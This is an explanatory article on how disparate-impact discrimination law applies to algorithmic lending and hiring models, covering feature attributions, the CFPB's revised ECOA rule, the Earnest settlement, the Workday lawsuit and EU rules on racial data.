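Claimants in a disparate-impact case don't have to prove intent to discriminate. In employment cases, courts generally use a three-step test. Suppose an employer rejects every applicant with a prior arrest, and as a result accepts 40% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants.

1. The claimant shows that a practice produces different outcomes by race. The acceptance rates do this without any attributions, since their ratio of 0.5 is well below four fifths. But the claimant also has to identify the practice responsible, and an attribution can help with that. In this case, it assigns the whole gap to prior arrests.
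2. The employer can reply that the practice is a business necessity. An attribution shows how much arrests matter to the model, not whether they predict who will do the job well. The employer needs evidence about job performance, and the claimant needs similar evidence to challenge it.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant has to prove that there is a less discriminatory alternative, which would serve the same purpose with less disparate impact and without undue hardship for the employer. An attribution may suggest which features to change, but it doesn't show what a changed model would do.

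Feature attributions are easiest to overrate at the third step. In the FinRegLab study, automated searches generally produced better alternatives than deleting the top-ranked features did.

Lenders have fewer ways to justify a disparity. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business objective that courts have accepted as a justification in lending cases. Courts have rejected "market forces", such as a borrower's willingness to pay more. So if an attribution assigns a gap in interest rates to a feature that predicts which customers will not shop around, the lender would have difficulty defending the gap, even if the feature is profitable.

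### Examining how a model was built or what it does

Scholars disagree about how much a model's inputs can prove. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager who rejects an applicant may hide the reason or not know it, and nobody can rerun the manager's decision with a different applicant, whereas an auditor can query a model as often as necessary.

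Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between the program that scores people and the program that builds it from past data. People make choices when they set up the second program, including which outcome to predict and which inputs to collect. If organisations had to keep records of these choices, an auditor could change one of them, retrain the model and measure how the racial gap changed. Any gap that remained after the auditor had tested all the choices would reflect differences that existed between the groups before anyone built the model.

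Fair-lending law has traditionally focused on what lenders consider when they set prices. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, calls this reliance on inputs a fallacy in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). She simulated algorithmic pricing with real mortgage data and found that excluding race did not keep information about race out of the model, and that excluding every proxy was not feasible. Limiting models to approved inputs made them less accurate, which could hurt people whom lenders had previously excluded. She proposes that regulators test a lender's pricing rule on a set of borrowers and compare the resulting prices, even in disparate-treatment cases.

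Kleinberg and colleagues agree with Gillis that deleting race from a model does not make it fair, and that using race can sometimes reduce a disparity. They differ on where to look for proof. Kleinberg and colleagues would have an auditor request the training data, the label and the inputs the developer considered, and then rebuild the model in different ways. Gillis would have the auditor decide which borrowers count as similar, and then run the finished model on a test population.

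The instability of attributions supports Gillis. The two rules that scored every resident of the segregated town identically had different race attributions, but a test of outcomes would have treated them alike. However, such a test can fail if the auditor measures the wrong outcome, such as costs instead of illness in the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. They retrained the model with different labels, which is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. (Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both papers.) An auditor would therefore be better off with both kinds of access.

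### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private claimants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

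The largest change for auditors is in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race. For decades, the regulation that implements it recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21. Neutral criteria are now illegal under the regulation only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people with a protected characteristic.

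The CFPB's argument depends on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which includes the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". The CFPB found no such wording in ECOA. It also worried that lenders would adjust their policies by race to avoid lawsuits. Opponents pointed to a statement in a 1976 Senate report that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

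Before the change, an audit that traced a racial gap to one feature provided initial evidence for a claim under the federal regulation. Now a claimant also needs evidence that the lender meant the feature to stand in for race. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, but the agency declined to add that confirmation to the rule. It also left courts to decide whether statistics alone can establish intentional discrimination.

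| Setting | US federal law | Can a claimant win without proving intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | Yes |
| Housing, including mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Yes |
| Other credit | ECOA | Not according to the CFPB; the Supreme Court has not decided |
| Programmes with federal funding | Title VI | No |
| Government decisions, such as detention | Equal Protection Clause | No |

The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, as LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out.

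Two advocacy groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in May 2026 over its revised ECOA rule. The companies help lenders detect and explain bias in their models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), so they have a commercial interest as well as a legal argument. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, and expects the losing side to appeal.

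### A feature that led to a settlement

State law can still apply to a model whose developer intended no harm. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement that linked a racial disparity to a specific feature, the Cohort Default Rate. This is the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default on their loans, so an applicant could get a worse score because of other people's defaults.

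The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* that Earnest used this rate in its refinancing model until September 2017. The model was a scorecard with variables and weights chosen by people, and the default rate had its own subscore. The state said the subscore made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

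Attributions would have suited this model well if it added up its subscores. An auditor could have compared the default rate's average attribution for each racial group to find how much of the gap in scores came through that feature. The settlement document gives no such figure and doesn't mention attributions. It also doesn't show whether a court would have found the use of the feature lawful, because the parties never had to prove their sides of the case, which were that the feature was necessary (Earnest) and that there was a better alternative (the state).

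The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and did not test the effect of certain individual inputs. Earnest had designed a later model, at least in part, to reproduce decisions from the refinancing product. If those decisions were biased, the new model's labels would have been biased too, and its attributions could not have revealed this.

Earnest agreed to stop using the default rate, according to the state's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). It must also test its lending models every year and keep the inputs, the prediction and the decision for each application. An outside auditor would need these records to rerun past decisions.

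The CFPB's new rule weakens part of the legal basis for such a case. Massachusetts alleged that each use of the default rate violated ECOA, and therefore the state's consumer protection law. But it separately alleged that using the rate was an unfair practice under state law, a claim that does not depend on how the CFPB interprets ECOA.

The case also involved a law that comes close to requiring attributions, because a lender that declines an application must give the applicant specific reasons. Earnest's staff chose reasons from a menu that at times left out educational features the models used, so they sometimes selected an inaccurate reason. An attribution could identify the features that lowered a score, but which features it identified would depend on the comparison group.

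### State and city rules on hiring

Other states have passed laws about automated hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect in October 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

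New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit each year for automated hiring tools, and employers must publish a summary. The auditor does not need feature attributions. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members who advance. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor uses the share who score above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get its impact ratio. Auditors do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

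The median can hide a disparity among the people an employer hires. Suppose half of the applicants are Black and half are white, and the employer interviews only the top tenth:

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 45% | 55% | 0.82 |
| Score in the top tenth | 5% | 15% | 0.33 |

An employer could publish the first ratio while choosing whom to interview in a way that produces the second. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so publishing a poor result does not in itself violate it, though a claimant could use the result as evidence in a Title VII case. Mills reports that the penalty for violating Local Law 144 can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

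### The Workday case

A lawsuit against the software company Workday may show how American courts apply disparate impact to AI hiring tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and never got one. Some rejections came within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. A judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools evaluate qualifications.

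An auditor with access to the tools could replace "Morehouse" with the name of a similar college and see whether the score changed. That would be good evidence about the model, but the plaintiffs also have to connect the score to the rejections. In filings from November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes, Workday disputes this connection in several ways:

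- The plaintiffs challenge three features of the software, which two companies built with different training data. Each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject.
- More than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim in the same case, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them.
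- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from Workday did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and almost 500 that did not.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections have usually been rejected. Their experiences would look similar at employers that used a feature and at those that did not, even if the software was biased. A better test would compare the gap between Black and white applicants' success rates at the two kinds of employer. The other arguments are harder to answer with a model audit, because a different configuration may need a separate audit and a biased score causes no rejection if nobody uses it.

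The court has not ruled on these arguments. It will hear them on March 9, 2027, along with the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of much larger groups, including one for race.

### Proving that a fairer model exists

A claimant who proves that a model caused a disparity may still lose at the third step. Cen and colleagues imagine someone challenging an AI tool that screens applications and video interviews. The claimant tries to train a fairer model but cannot afford the computing power. The developer refuses to share its training data or the model, and the judge agrees that both are trade secrets. Existing methods for identifying other possible models do not work with text and video. The claimant cannot produce an alternative and gives up.

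Cen and colleagues argue that the claimant should only have to show that a fairer model exists, without building it. They use a Pareto frontier, which is the set of best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that models of a given size could achieve. For example, suppose the employer's model selects white applicants at a rate 20 percentage points higher than Black applicants. If the frontier shows that an equally accurate model could have a gap of 12 points, a less discriminatory alternative exists. If the employer's model is already on the frontier, narrowing the gap would reduce accuracy.

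Finding the frontier for a large model would normally require training many large models. Cen and colleagues instead derived a formula for how an upper bound on the frontier changes with the size of the model and the amount of training data. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula to their results and extrapolates to the size of the employer's model. The claimant does this without access to the employer's model, but needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the developer used to train it.

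The method would lower the cost of bringing a claim, but the employer or developer still has to provide most of this information. The claimant also needs to know the race of the people in the data, which can be an obstacle, as the Workday plaintiffs' missing data on age show. Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on synthetic data, and only for one measure of accuracy and one of fairness, the difference in selection rates. A judge would have to accept an extrapolation from small models to a large one. The employer could also argue that finding the better model would have been an undue hardship. Cen and colleagues suggest using the distance from the frontier to estimate how easily the employer could have found it.

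### The burden of proof and racial data in Europe

European claimants have, in principle, a lighter burden of proof. Under the Racial Equality Directive, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none. The defendant must also show that a rule with unequal effects was necessary, including why a less harmful rule would not have worked. A large gap between groups, together with attributions that trace it to one feature, might be enough to shift the burden.

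The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, including tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits, to examine their training data for possible biases and take steps to prevent them. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, but it does not require Shapley values or any other particular method. The Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for tools like these until December 2027 at the latest.

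European organisations often lack the data to compare racial groups, because EU privacy law generally forbids processing information about racial or ethnic origin. Article 10 of the AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems who need the information to detect and correct bias. They may use it only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. They also may not give other parties access to it, so the exception helps a company audit its own model but does not give a claimant's auditor that data.
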